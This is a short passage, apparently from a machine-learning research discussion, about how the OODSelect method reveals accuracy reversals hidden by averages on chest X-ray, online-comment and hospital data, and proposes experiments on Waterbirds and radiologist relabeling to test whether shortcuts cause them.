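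The checks show that averages hide real reversals for chest X-rays, online comments and one of the hospitals, but not that shortcuts cause those reversals. Running OODSelect on data with a known shortcut, such as Waterbirds, would help settle the cause, because researchers could count how many of the selected pictures come from the minority groups. For the X-rays, radiologists could relabel a sample of the selected scans without knowing the original labels.
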